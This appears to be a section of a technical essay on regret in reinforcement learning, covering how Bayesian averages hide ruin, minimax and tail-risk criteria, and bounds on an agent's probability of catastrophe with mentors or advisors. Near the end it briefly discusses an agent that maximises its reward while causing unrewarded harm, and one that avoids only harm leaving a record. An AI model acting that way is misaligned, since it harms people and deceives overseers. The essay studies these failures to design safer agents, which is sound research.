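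The two agents also differ in what they can achieve with a mediocre advisor. If a mentor always steps on Lever 2, a bird that does the same has no regret by the standard of Plaut and colleagues, although Lever 1 gives more reward. Kosoy's agent would find Lever 1 if the advisor sometimes steps on it. But an agent that stays close to its mentor's behaviour has an advantage when it asks for help, because it rarely brings about a situation that the mentor would not have. The objection about reactors and unfamiliar gadgets is therefore much weaker against it.

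## How an average over a prior can hide ruin

In Kosoy's theorem about agents with an advisor, the regret bound for a single environment is N times the bound on the average over N hypotheses. An agent acts in only one environment, and its average regret over the prior can be tiny even if that environment ruins it. This can happen because the environment has little weight in the prior, because regret shrinks at different speeds in different environments, because the class is uncountable, or because of how one divides uncertainty between the hypotheses and chance. The examples below use illustrative numbers, chosen to show one effect at a time.

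### Environments with little weight

Regret never exceeds 1, so an environment with prior probability w adds at most w to Bayesian regret, even if the agent is ruined there. For example, the untestable button from the section on posterior sampling permanently replaces a safe reward of 0.5 per step with 1 if it is excellent and with 0 if it is deadly. If the prior probability is 0.999 that the button is excellent and 0.001 that it is deadly, the Bayes-optimal agent presses it immediately. The agent's regret is 0.5 if the button is deadly and 0 otherwise, so its Bayesian regret is 0.0005 at every γ.

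The limit as γ approaches one exposes this kind of ruin, since 0.0005 never shrinks to zero. But in practice one often knows only that Bayesian regret is below some ε at the γ in use. Such a bound does not limit regret in any environment whose weight is ε or less, and fewer than 1/ε environments can have more weight than that. A Bayesian regret of 0.01 therefore limits regret in fewer than 100 environments. If the prior consists of the million or so equally probable passwords from the earlier lock example, the agent could fail completely with more than 10,000 of them and still have a Bayesian regret of 0.01.

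A low prior weight on the true environment also hurts an agent that can recover from its mistakes, but the loss per step shrinks over time. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies posterior sampling in a bandit with two levers and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a small prior probability p, the agent's total regret over T steps is of order √(T/p) in the hardest cases. For p = 0.0001 and a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent loses an average of 0.1 per step in that environment, which adds only 0.00001 per step to the average over the prior. After 100 million steps the loss falls to 0.01 per step, whereas an agent that presses the deadly button loses 0.5 per step forever.

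Training an agent on a random mix of tasks can fail in a similar way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a simulated mouse that is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner also does well. Suppose training finds a policy whose average value is within ε of the best. If the mazes with cheese elsewhere have a total probability of at most ε, that policy may ignore the cheese in all of them.

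In their experiments, ordinary training produced this failure in two of three tasks unless the rare kind of maze made up about 10% of the training mazes. In the third task, 1% was enough to prevent it. The mouse sees the whole maze, so its regret comes from imperfect training rather than ignorance of its environment, but failures in rare mazes still add little to the average.

### Warnings that come too late

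The next example has a learnable prior, and the Bayes-optimal agent's regret goes to zero in every environment. The agent again earns 0.5 per step until it makes the irreversible choice to press a button. With probability 1/2, the button is excellent. With probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it is deadly and a warning appears after n steps.

Let γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, and suppose the agent waits 20 steps and then presses if it has seen no warning. There are three cases:

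- If the button is excellent, the agent loses 0.5 on each of 20 steps, so its regret is about 0.00001. This case has weight 1/2 and adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the average.
- If the button is deadly and the warning comes within 20 steps, the agent never presses and has no regret.
- If the button is deadly and the warning comes later, the agent presses and its regret is almost exactly 0.5. All these environments together have weight 2⁻²¹, so they add about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

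The Bayesian regret is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, yet the agent ruins itself in every environment with n above 20.

A more patient agent can wait longer. If its waiting time grows without limit as γ approaches one, but more slowly than the effective horizon, the agent waits long enough for any given warning once γ is close enough to one, and the reward it loses by waiting becomes negligible. Regret then goes to zero in each environment. But at every γ the waiting time is finite, so infinitely many warnings come too late. The table shows the waiting times of the Bayes-optimal agent.

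| Discount factor γ | Steps before pressing | Bayesian regret | Regret in every environment with a later warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.018 | 0.47 |
| 0.9999 | 13 | 0.00036 | 0.499 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 0.0000052 | 0.49999 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁸ | 26 | 0.000000069 | 0.5 |

As the Bayesian regret falls, the loss in the environments that still ruin the agent grows slightly, because the agent presses earlier relative to its horizon. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines learnability one environment at a time, and this example meets that definition. It would fail a stricter definition that required a single γ to make regret small in all environments at once.

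No other policy would pass the stricter test either. Let x be the expected value of γ^t, where t is the step at which the agent presses the button if no warning ever comes. The agent's regret is 0.5(1−x) if the button is excellent, and it approaches 0.5x in deadly environments as the warning comes later. These two values add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. For every γ, the agent's regret therefore reaches at least 0.25, or comes arbitrarily close to it, in one of the two cases.

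### A coin of unknown bias

In both examples so far, every environment has positive weight. With an uncountable class, an agent's Bayesian regret can vanish even though its regret in some environment doesn't shrink. This happened in the earlier example of a light that stays green forever, where the agent followed an odd policy, but it can also happen to a sensible agent.

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and the prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent must choose between two buttons and can't change its choice after pressing one. Button A is good if θ is at least 1/2, and B is good otherwise. The good button gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives 0. Before pressing, the agent can watch as many coin tosses as it likes, but it earns no reward while watching. It watches an odd number of tosses, then presses A if most were heads and B if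 most were tails.

With m tosses, the probability of pressing the wrong button, averaged over θ, is about 0.4/√m. The agent also loses about m(1−γ) by waiting. Both losses approach zero as the horizon grows if m also grows, but more slowly than the horizon. In the table, m is close to the horizon to the power of 2/3.

| Discount factor γ | Tosses | Bayesian regret | Regret at θ = 0.6 | Regret at θ = 0.501 | Regret at θ = 0.5 |
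|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 101 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 10,001 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.505 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,001 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.024 | 0.5005 |

At θ = 0.501 the agent eventually succeeds, given a very long horizon, but at θ = 0.5 it presses the wrong button half the time, however many tosses it watches. The Bayes-optimal agent can stop watching whenever the evidence is strong enough, but it also treats heads and tails alike, so it too errs about half the time at θ = 0.5.

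A different policy would succeed for every θ. With 10,001 tosses, an agent could press A whenever more than 45% were heads. It would almost never err at θ = 0.5, but would usually err when θ is between 0.45 and 0.5, which adds about 0.05 to its Bayesian regret. If the threshold approaches 50% slowly enough as the number of tosses grows, regret goes to zero at every θ. So the class is learnable, but the Bayes-optimal family fails to learn it, which can't happen with a countable class and a non-dogmatic prior. The Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to protect itself at θ = 0.5 because the uniform prior gives that exact value probability zero. It would have a reason if the prior gave that value a positive probability, even 0.001.

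Results about beliefs have a similar limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that beliefs converge on the true theory if the theories form a countable set, each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the true theory has positive prior probability. They note that the argument fails for uncountable sets, where it is hard to determine which true theories the beliefs would converge on. In the coin example the beliefs do converge, since the agent becomes ever more certain that θ is close to 0.5. But the agent still can't tell which side of 0.5 θ is on, which is what its choice depends on.

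In the coin example, when the agent learns about one value of θ, it also learns about nearby values. Liu and Li observe that without any such connection between hypotheses, posterior sampling over an uncountable class can have regret that grows in proportion to time under most hypotheses in the class.

### Dividing uncertainty between hypotheses and chance

Bayesian regret also depends on how we describe the agent's uncertainty. In the two-button example from the first section, the regret disappeared once a coin flip inside a single environment determined which button was good, although the agent was just as likely to end up with nothing. With even credences, the same change lowers Bayesian regret from 0.5 to 0.

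Suppose, as an intermediate case, that A is good with probability b in one environment, B is good with probability b in the other, and the agent thinks the two environments equally probable. An agent that knew its environment would get b, so the Bayesian regret is b − 0.5.

| b | Value with knowledge of the environment | Value without it | Bayesian regret | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
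| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent's beliefs about what will happen after each press are the same in every row, and only the benchmark changes. Merging hypotheses can lower the benchmark but never raise it, because the best policy for a mixture can't do better on average than using the best policy for each part.

In the discussion of the research agenda for AI alignment, Kosoy pointed out that whether an action enters a trap depends on how one partitions the prior into hypotheses. In Kosoy's terms, it depends on which uncertainty is subjective (a property of the agent's state of knowledge) and which is objective (inherent unpredictability in the world). If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment and, by definition, no trap.

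Regret counts ordinary bad luck if one tries to avoid the problem by always using the finest possible division, in which each hypothesis settles every chance event in advance. Suppose two levers each release seeds with probability 0.5 at every step, independently. A bird that knew all the outcomes beforehand would get seeds whenever at least one lever was going to release them, which is 75% of the time. A bird without that knowledge gets them 50% of the time, so its regret is 0.25 even though it has nothing left to learn. A useful division puts into the hypotheses what the agent could in some sense have known, and people may reasonably disagree about what that includes.

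### The case for averaging

A defender of Bayesian regret can accept all these examples and deny that they show a fault. The agent that presses after 19 steps without a warning ruins itself in infinitely many environments, but these have a total probability of about one in a million. Waiting a twentieth step would lose slightly more on average than it would save. If the prior represents the agent's beliefs and the rewards represent what matters, the agent has made the right choice. The number of environments in which it fails means little by itself, because adding irrelevant details can split any environment into many.

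The defender can also point out that the simplest alternative, maximising the lowest value over all the environments, leads to paralysis. An agent that did this would never press the button in the warning example, because the warning might always come later. It would earn 0.5 forever even if the button was excellent. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) describes an even worse case. If the worst environment gives zero reward whatever the agent does, every policy has the same lowest value, so the standard can't be used to choose between them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism of this kind did more harm than good.

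Judging an agent by its highest regret instead of its lowest value avoids the problem of the environment without rewards, because every agent has zero regret there. But often no agent can keep its regret small in every environment. With the two buttons, every agent has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the environments. In the warning example, no agent can get its highest regret much below 0.25.

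These arguments are convincing if the prior deserves trust, but weaker if it was chosen for convenience or gives too little weight to the real environment. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, note that Bayesian regret bounds generally assume that the algorithm knows the prior the environment is drawn from. A regret bound that holds in the worst environment also bounds Bayesian regret, whatever the prior.

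### Minimax regret

An agent that can't guarantee small regret everywhere can still make its highest regret as small as possible. This minimax-regret standard doesn't use the agent's prior, but it is closely connected to Bayesian regret. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) treats the problem as a game between an experimenter, who picks a policy, and nature, which picks the environment. Under suitable conditions, the lowest possible worst-case regret equals the lowest possible Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior, the one that makes this Bayesian regret largest. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) describes this Bayesian regret as the result when the environment moves first and the agent responds with the best policy for that prior. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision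 Making* (2021) proves the equality under certain conditions and says it should hold far more generally.

For the two buttons, the least favourable prior gives each environment probability 0.5. Every policy then has a Bayesian regret of 0.5, which is also the worst-case regret of an agent that tosses a fair coin. An agent that always presses B is also Bayes-optimal for this prior, but its worst-case regret is 1. Finding the least favourable prior and a Bayes-optimal policy for it therefore doesn't guarantee a minimax policy, as Kleine Buening and colleagues emphasise. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) similarly cautions that an algorithm that needs to know the prior doesn't provide an algorithm for the worst case, even if its Bayesian regret is small for every prior.

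Some evidence suggests that minimax policies hold up better when the prior is wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues generated sets of 16 small MDPs and compared the minimax policy with the best policy for a uniform prior. The minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret. They also trained policies for MDPs with five states and two actions, and tested them under six priors. Their approximate minimax policy was the most robust overall.

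Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger result for the mouse. If a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its regret is at most ε in every maze, however rare. To approximate such a policy, they used training methods in which an adversary looks for mazes where the mouse has high regret and trains it on those more often. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all these methods succeeded when rare mazes made up 1% of the mazes, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best method succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share they tried, down to 0.001%, but it was given the exact best possible score for each maze. When the adversary had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the most complex task.

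The guarantee is strong because the mouse can see where the cheese is, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. When the agent can't see the relevant fact, the bound also has to include the regret that no policy can avoid. In the two-button example, that unavoidable regret is 0.5, so minimax regret offers little protection.

Minimizing the highest regret can also greatly increase Bayesian regret. In the warning example with γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, one minimax policy waits about 693,000 steps before it presses the button. This reduces the highest regret from 0.5 to 0.25, but raises Bayesian regret from about 0.000005 to 0.125. The wait is right for an agent that thinks a very late warning is as probable as an excellent button, but far too long for one that believes the original prior.

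The least favourable prior is often hard to defend as a belief. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that for bandits it depends heavily on the discount factor and the number of levers, but the discount factor is no evidence about how often a lever gives a reward. Solving directly for this prior or for the minimax policy is also intractable except in very simple problems, according to *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization* (2024).

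### Tail risk and plausible worst cases

Some measures fall between the average and the worst case because they use only the worst part of the distribution. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) restates an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the average under the worst reweighting of the probabilities that multiplies none of them by more than 1/α. With α = 0.01, an environment with a prior probability of one in a million can count as having a probability of at most one in 10,000.

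The effect depends on whether one applies the measure to value or to regret. The table compares the best fixed waiting times under each measure in the warning example, at γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶.

| Measure | Steps before pressing | Bayesian regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 19 | 0.0000052 | 0.5 |
| Average regret over the worst 1% | 25 | 0.0000063 | 0.5 |
| Highest regret | about 693,000 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
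| Average value over the worst 1% | never presses | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lowest value | never presses | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Applying the tail measure to value makes the agent never press the button, just as the worst-case criterion does, because the worst 1% consists of environments where the button is deadly and never pressing is the best the agent can do. Applying it to regret makes the agent wait six more steps, with almost no loss. The warnings that come too late are then 64 times less probable in total, though there are still infinitely many of them.

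Tail measures also differ in how they treat chance. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) first calculates the agent's expected value in each environment, then averages over the worst environments. For the two buttons with even credences and α = 0.5, an agent that always presses B scores 0 if there are two environments, but 0.5 if a coin inside a single environment decides the outcome. The measure therefore depends on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses, as regret does.

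Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the total reward the agent collects, so it covers both ignorance of the environment and chance within it. Their example is a taxi route through the city centre, which is fast on average but occasionally very slow because of unknown traffic conditions combined with unlucky traffic lights. By this measure the two buttons score 0 under either description, since the worst half of the outcomes are all ruin. Of the measures discussed here, this one best addresses the problem of how to divide uncertainty, but it also penalises risks that no amount of knowledge could remove.

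Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers only the most probable environments, adding them in order until their combined current probability reaches β, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. Because such an agent explores little, it sometimes hands a decision to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of its policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the agent defers to the mentor less and less often. They also prove that for a suitable class of events, a high enough β makes it very unlikely that the agent itself ever causes an event that has never happened before.

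Pessimism of this kind isn't always more cautious than averaging. In the warning example, an agent with β = 0.95 and no mentor ignores all the deadly environments once the excellent one has a probability above 0.95. That happens after 5 steps without a warning, so the agent presses 14 steps before the Bayes-optimal agent does. To wait 20 steps, it would need β = 0.999999. The Bayes-optimal agent accounts for its long horizon when it decides how much risk to accept, whereas a fixed β doesn't depend on the horizon.

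Bengio and colleagues apply a similar idea to single actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its predictions, the majority can outvote the member who is right. For example, if one member in ten is certain that an action will be disastrous and the others see no danger, the average risk estimate is only 10%. Using the highest estimate would never understate the risk, but then any theory, however implausible, could block an action. So Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1−δ, the highest risk estimate among the remaining theories is never too low, provided that α is below δ times the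 prior probability of the true theory.

The low weight of the true environment is therefore a problem here too. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.001 and δ is 0.01, α has to be below 0.00001, which lets in many implausible theories. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a bandit with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, the safeguard rarely intervened and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that averaged over the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

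## What a regret bound says about the probability of catastrophe

Regret measures lost reward, but someone deciding whether to switch on an agent may care more about the probability that it causes a disaster. Small regret limits this probability because a disastrous action loses a lot of reward. To find the limit, we first work out how much each action adds to the regret.

### How much each action gives up

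As in the section on traps, let V(s, γ) be the best normalised value obtainable from state s, and Q(s, a, γ) the best value still obtainable after taking action a there. The action gives up the difference, V(s, γ) − Q(s, a, γ), which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. If gₙ is the amount the agent gives up at step n, its regret is the expected discounted sum of these amounts:

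Reg = E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …].

To prove this, recall that Q gives the current reward a weight of 1−γ and the best value from the next state a weight of γ. On average, gₙ therefore equals

V(sₙ) − (1−γ)Rₙ − γV(sₙ₊₁).

If we multiply this by γⁿ and sum over all steps, the last part of each term cancels the first part of the next. This leaves V(s₀) minus the normalised sum of rewards, which is the best value minus the agent's value.

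This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. The note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives it one step at a time and cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it by the same cancellation. If the environment is not an MDP, the whole history replaces the state.

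As a check, suppose that an agent with the upgradable machine waits one step and then overloads it, at γ = 0.99. Waiting gives up 0.005 and overloading gives up 0.960, so the regret is 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.960, or about 0.955. We get the same figure by subtracting the value of the agent's rewards from the value of the best policy. The agent collects 0.5 and then 1, which is worth 0.015, and the best policy is worth 0.970.

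### From regret to probability

Call an action catastrophic if it gives up at least Δ, and let τ be the step at which the agent first takes such an action. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the regret is at least the contribution from step τ:

E[γ^τ; catastrophe] ≤ Reg/Δ.

The left-hand side is the average of γ^τ, counted as zero if the agent never takes a catastrophic action. If the catastrophe comes by step t, then γ^τ is at least γᵗ. Therefore

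P(catastrophe by step t) ≤ γ⁻ᵗ · Reg/Δ.

After one effective horizon, the factor γ⁻ᵗ is about e, or 2.72. The argument is a form of Markov's inequality, which implies that a non-negative quantity with a small average is rarely large.

Averaging both sides over the prior gives the same inequality for Bayesian regret and the prior-averaged probability of catastrophe. Suppose the Bayesian regret is 0.001 and Δ is 1/2, as when an agent presses a deadly button and loses a safe reward of 0.5 per step. The prior-averaged probability of catastrophe within one effective horizon is then at most about 0.0054. If the true environment has prior probability 0.01, regret in that environment can be as high as 0.1, and the bound on the probability of catastrophe there rises to about 0.54.

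| Time in effective horizons | Factor γ⁻ᵗ | Bound averaged over the prior | Bound in an environment of weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0022 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0054 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.040 | none |
| 5 | 148 | 0.30 | none |

If γ is the probability of surviving each step, no extra factor is needed. The agent reaches step τ with probability γ^τ, so E[γ^τ; catastrophe] is the probability that the agent takes a catastrophic action during its life. In this example, that probability is at most 0.002.

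The inequality can hold with equality. In the previous section, an agent immediately pressed a button that had a 0.001 probability of being deadly, and its Bayesian regret was 0.0005. Dividing by Δ = 1/2 gives 0.001, which is exactly the probability of catastrophe.

An agent can also ruin itself through a series of small gambles. Suppose an action destroys the machine with probability p, destruction loses L, and the agent is no better off than before if the machine survives. The action then gives up at least pL. The probability of ruin by step t is the expected sum of these probabilities up to that step, so the inequality holds with L in place of Δ. For example, a mild overload with p = 0.01 gives up only about 0.01. Ten of them give up almost 0.1 in total and destroy the machine with probability almost 0.1.

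The size of Δ depends on how the designer scales the rewards. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the best conceivable outcome is far better than ordinary safe operation, then losing safe operation forever might lower the value by only 0.01. A Bayesian regret of 0.001 then guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe over one horizon is at most 0.27.

Guaranteeing a small probability of catastrophe requires very small regret, and so a very long horizon. Suppose that regret equals (1−γ)^(1/4), the rate in Kosoy's bound for agents with an advisor, ignoring constants. A regret of 0.01 then requires 1−γ = 10⁻⁸, or a horizon of 100 million steps. A regret of one in a million requires 1−γ = 10⁻²⁴, or a horizon of 10²⁴ steps, which would take about 32 million years at a billion steps per second. The factor e/Δ increases the required horizon further. With Δ = 1/2, bounding the probability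 of catastrophe over one horizon by 0.01 requires a regret of about 0.0018, and so a horizon of about 90 billion steps instead of 100 million.

### What the bound leaves out

Regret compares the agent with the best policy, so it doesn't count any risk that the best policy also takes. Suppose that a machine earns 0.4 per step, and that a refit is equally likely to raise this to 1 forever or to destroy the machine. Refitting is optimal because it is worth about 0.5 per step on average, so an agent that refits has zero regret even though it has a 50% chance of destroying the machine.

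The best policy may also need time to remove a danger. In the earlier example of the leaking machine, the machine has a 0.0001 probability of being destroyed at each step until someone closes the right valve. If it takes 500 steps to reach the valve, even the best policy loses the machine with a probability of about 0.05. Kosoy's essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* gives a bound that covers dangers of this kind.

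In some problems, ruin is certain under every policy. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) gives the agent a starting budget that rises with its gains and falls with its losses, and defines ruin as running out. If every lever leads to certain ruin when played alone, then so does every policy, so the paper assumes that at least one lever offers some chance of survival. Even a lever that gains on average can lead to ruin. Suppose a lever adds 1 to the budget with probability 0.6 and subtracts 1 with probability 0.4. An agent that starts with 5 and always plays this lever runs out with a probability of about 0.13.

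The bound also weakens quickly beyond the effective horizon. With a Bayesian regret of 0.001 and Δ = 1/2, it exceeds 1 after about 6.2 horizons. An agent can therefore have tiny regret and still be certain to ruin itself later, like the earlier example that took a fatal action after (1−γ)⁻² steps. A designer who knows that the agent will run for T steps can prove the regret bound for a horizon of 10T, which keeps the factor γ⁻ᵗ to at most about 1.1 over the run.

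Finally, Δ measures only lost reward. An action that poisons a river but increases the output that the designer rewards may be optimal, in which case it loses no reward. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent's policy can lead to very bad states even if the agent's reward rarely differs from the designers' true utility.

Learning may not correct such a mismatch. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a signal appears when harm occurs with the theory that it appears when someone records harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the recording fails, the theory about records becomes more probable. An agent that believes this theory has no reason to avoid harm that leaves no record. A sufficiently cautious agent would keep considering both theories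 until the first failure. If it also counted tampering with the records as harm, it could try to avoid causing that failure.

### Safe agents with high regret

An agent can have a low probability of catastrophe and still have high regret, like the earlier agent that waits forever with its upgradable machine. A regret bound can therefore greatly overstate the danger. The agent that first ran a safe test for 100 steps had a regret of 0.095 at γ = 0.999, all of it from the time spent on the test. Pressing the wrong button gives up the full value of 1, so the inequality only shows that the probability of catastrophe within one horizon is at most 0.26, although the actual probability is zero.

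For an agent that learns from a mentor, there is a partial converse. Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, and derive from this that it also earns nearly as much reward. They stress that avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP would not be enough to show this. Their agent never observes rewards or risks, so it behaves the same way whatever function determines how dangerous each action is. Its guarantee therefore holds for all functions that meet their assumptions, and the proof uses one that reflects the MDP's transition probabilities. An agent that only waited could not have such a guarantee, because if the mentor never waits, some of these functions make waiting catastrophic.

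### When the average is the right number

The bound of 0.54 applies to a single environment, whereas the bound of 0.0054 is an average over the prior. The average is the right number for deciding whether to switch the agent on if the prior expresses the designer's own beliefs and these are well calibrated, meaning that things to which the designer assigns a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. The designer does not know which environment is the true one, and the average already includes the possibility that it is one where the agent does badly, weighted by its probability.

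The same average can still come from very different distributions of failures. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of the agent. If each copy's environment is drawn independently from the prior, the company should expect at most about 54 catastrophes within one horizon. If all the copies share one environment, the expected number is the same, but it might come from a 1% chance of about 5,400 catastrophes. A company that could survive losing 54 copies but not 5,400 needs to know more than the average.

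If the designer chose the agent's prior for convenience, the probability of catastrophe averaged over that prior is not the designer's own probability of catastrophe. The two are still related if the designer gives no environment more than 20 times the probability it has under the agent's prior. The agent's regret averaged over the designer's beliefs is then at most 20 times its Bayesian regret, by Russo and Van Roy's argument in the section on posterior sampling. In that case, the designer can be sure only that the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.11.

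### Limiting catastrophe directly

A designer can make the probability of catastrophe part of the objective instead of inferring it from regret. One simple rule is to block every action whose estimated risk exceeds some threshold. This limits the risk at each step, but small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action had a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm in one of their 25-step episodes would be about 93%.

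Another difficulty is that the estimated risk is usually an average over theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the probability of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior probability w. The average risk estimate is at least the true theory's current probability times the risk it predicts, so if the average is r, the true risk is at most r/(δw). For w = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, an average estimate of one in a million means that, with probability at least 99%, the true risk of that action is at most one in a hundred. If the average estimate is above one in ten thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

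*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) includes the total risk in the objective. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, with both evaluated on the same sequence of situations.

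Sublinear regret, the usual aim, is too weak to ensure that catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a 1/T risk of catastrophe at each of T steps. The risk per step goes to zero as T grows, but the probability of catastrophe over the whole run stays at about 63%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to shrink to zero as T grows. This is possible because the agent's settings depend on T, so an agent built for a longer run takes less risk from the start.

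Their agent predicts what the mentor would do and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. If one number describes each situation and T is one million, the agent makes about 100 wrong predictions, each with a risk of about 0.0001, for a total risk of about 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms. It also asks for help about 100,000 times. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues uses a more general proof. Its bound on the risk falls more slowly as T grows, but the agent asks for help less often. The table compares the two results for situations described by one number, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

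| Result | Total regret | Steps and questions for 0.01 | Steps and questions for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | T^(−1/3) | 10⁶ and 10⁵ | 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁵ |
| Later paper | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ and 10⁶ | 10²⁴ and 10¹⁸ |

The later paper also compares the logarithms of the two products. This makes little difference if both survival probabilities are high. But if the mentor survives with probability 0.01 and the agent with probability 0.001, the plain difference is only 0.009, while the difference in logarithms is 2.3. The logarithms therefore show that the agent does much worse than the mentor even when both are likely to fail. Either way, the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it doesn't make the agent safe if the mentor isn't. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

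They also prove that such a guarantee is impossible without some limit on the mentor's possible policies. In their construction, situations are points between 0 and 1, divided into many small sections. The agent has two actions, and in each section one is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky. What the mentor does in one section provides no information about any other. Suppose there are 100 million sections and 10 billion steps, the agent can ask one million questions, and the risk of a wrong action averages 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving all the steps is about 4 in a million, although the mentor is certain to survive.

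Kosoy's algorithm with an advisor also limits the risk directly, because the agent can enter a trap only if it has discarded the true hypothesis. The probability that it discards the true hypothesis, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most η(N−1), where η is the threshold for discarding one. With two hypotheses and η set to one in a million, the agent's risk is at most one in a million however long it runs. If the advisor takes an optimal action with probability above 0.1, the agent delegates to it about 7 million times on average, ignoring constants. The agent may still have high regret at moderate horizons, but it does not need a horizon of 10²⁴ steps to be safe.

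Cohen and Hutter's guarantee about events that have never happened before doesn't require a definition of harm, so it also covers harm that the rewards don't reflect. It doesn't protect against disasters that have already happened once. The agent is also computationally feasible only if its set of possible environments is very simple.

### The tail of the regret distribution

Regret in a single environment is also an average over everything that might happen to the agent there. An agent may do well in most runs and very badly in a few. For bandits, researchers have studied how probable the bad runs are by treating regret as a random quantity R(T), the total expected reward the agent loses over T steps by pulling inferior levers.

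The average regret of the best algorithms grows only as log T, so by Markov's inequality, the probability of losing some fixed share of all the reward is at most of order log(T)/T. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for certain families of reward distributions, no algorithm that learns in every environment can do better than a particular multiple of log T. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that the probability of a large loss is often not much smaller than Markov's bound for algorithms that reach this limit. For many reward distributions, any such algorithm loses more than x with a probability of roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed share of T. The probability that a run of a million steps is nearly useless is then roughly one in a million.

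These runs barely affect the average regret, but they account for most of the average squared regret, which grows at least about as fast as T. Over a million steps, the root-mean-square regret is therefore about 1,000 or more, even though the average regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

Fan and Glynn show that such a run most likely begins with unluckily low rewards from the best lever, which lead the agent to conclude that the lever is inferior and rarely try it again. An algorithm that minimises average regret tries a seemingly inferior lever just often enough to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T, since more trials would add more regret on average than they prevent.

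For rewards between 0 and 1, the tail of the regret distribution can be lighter. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, give the example of a best lever that always gives a reward of 1, so it can never have a run of low rewards. They prove that if rewards can take only finitely many values, Fan and Glynn's general lower bound gives the exact rate at which the probability of large regret falls.

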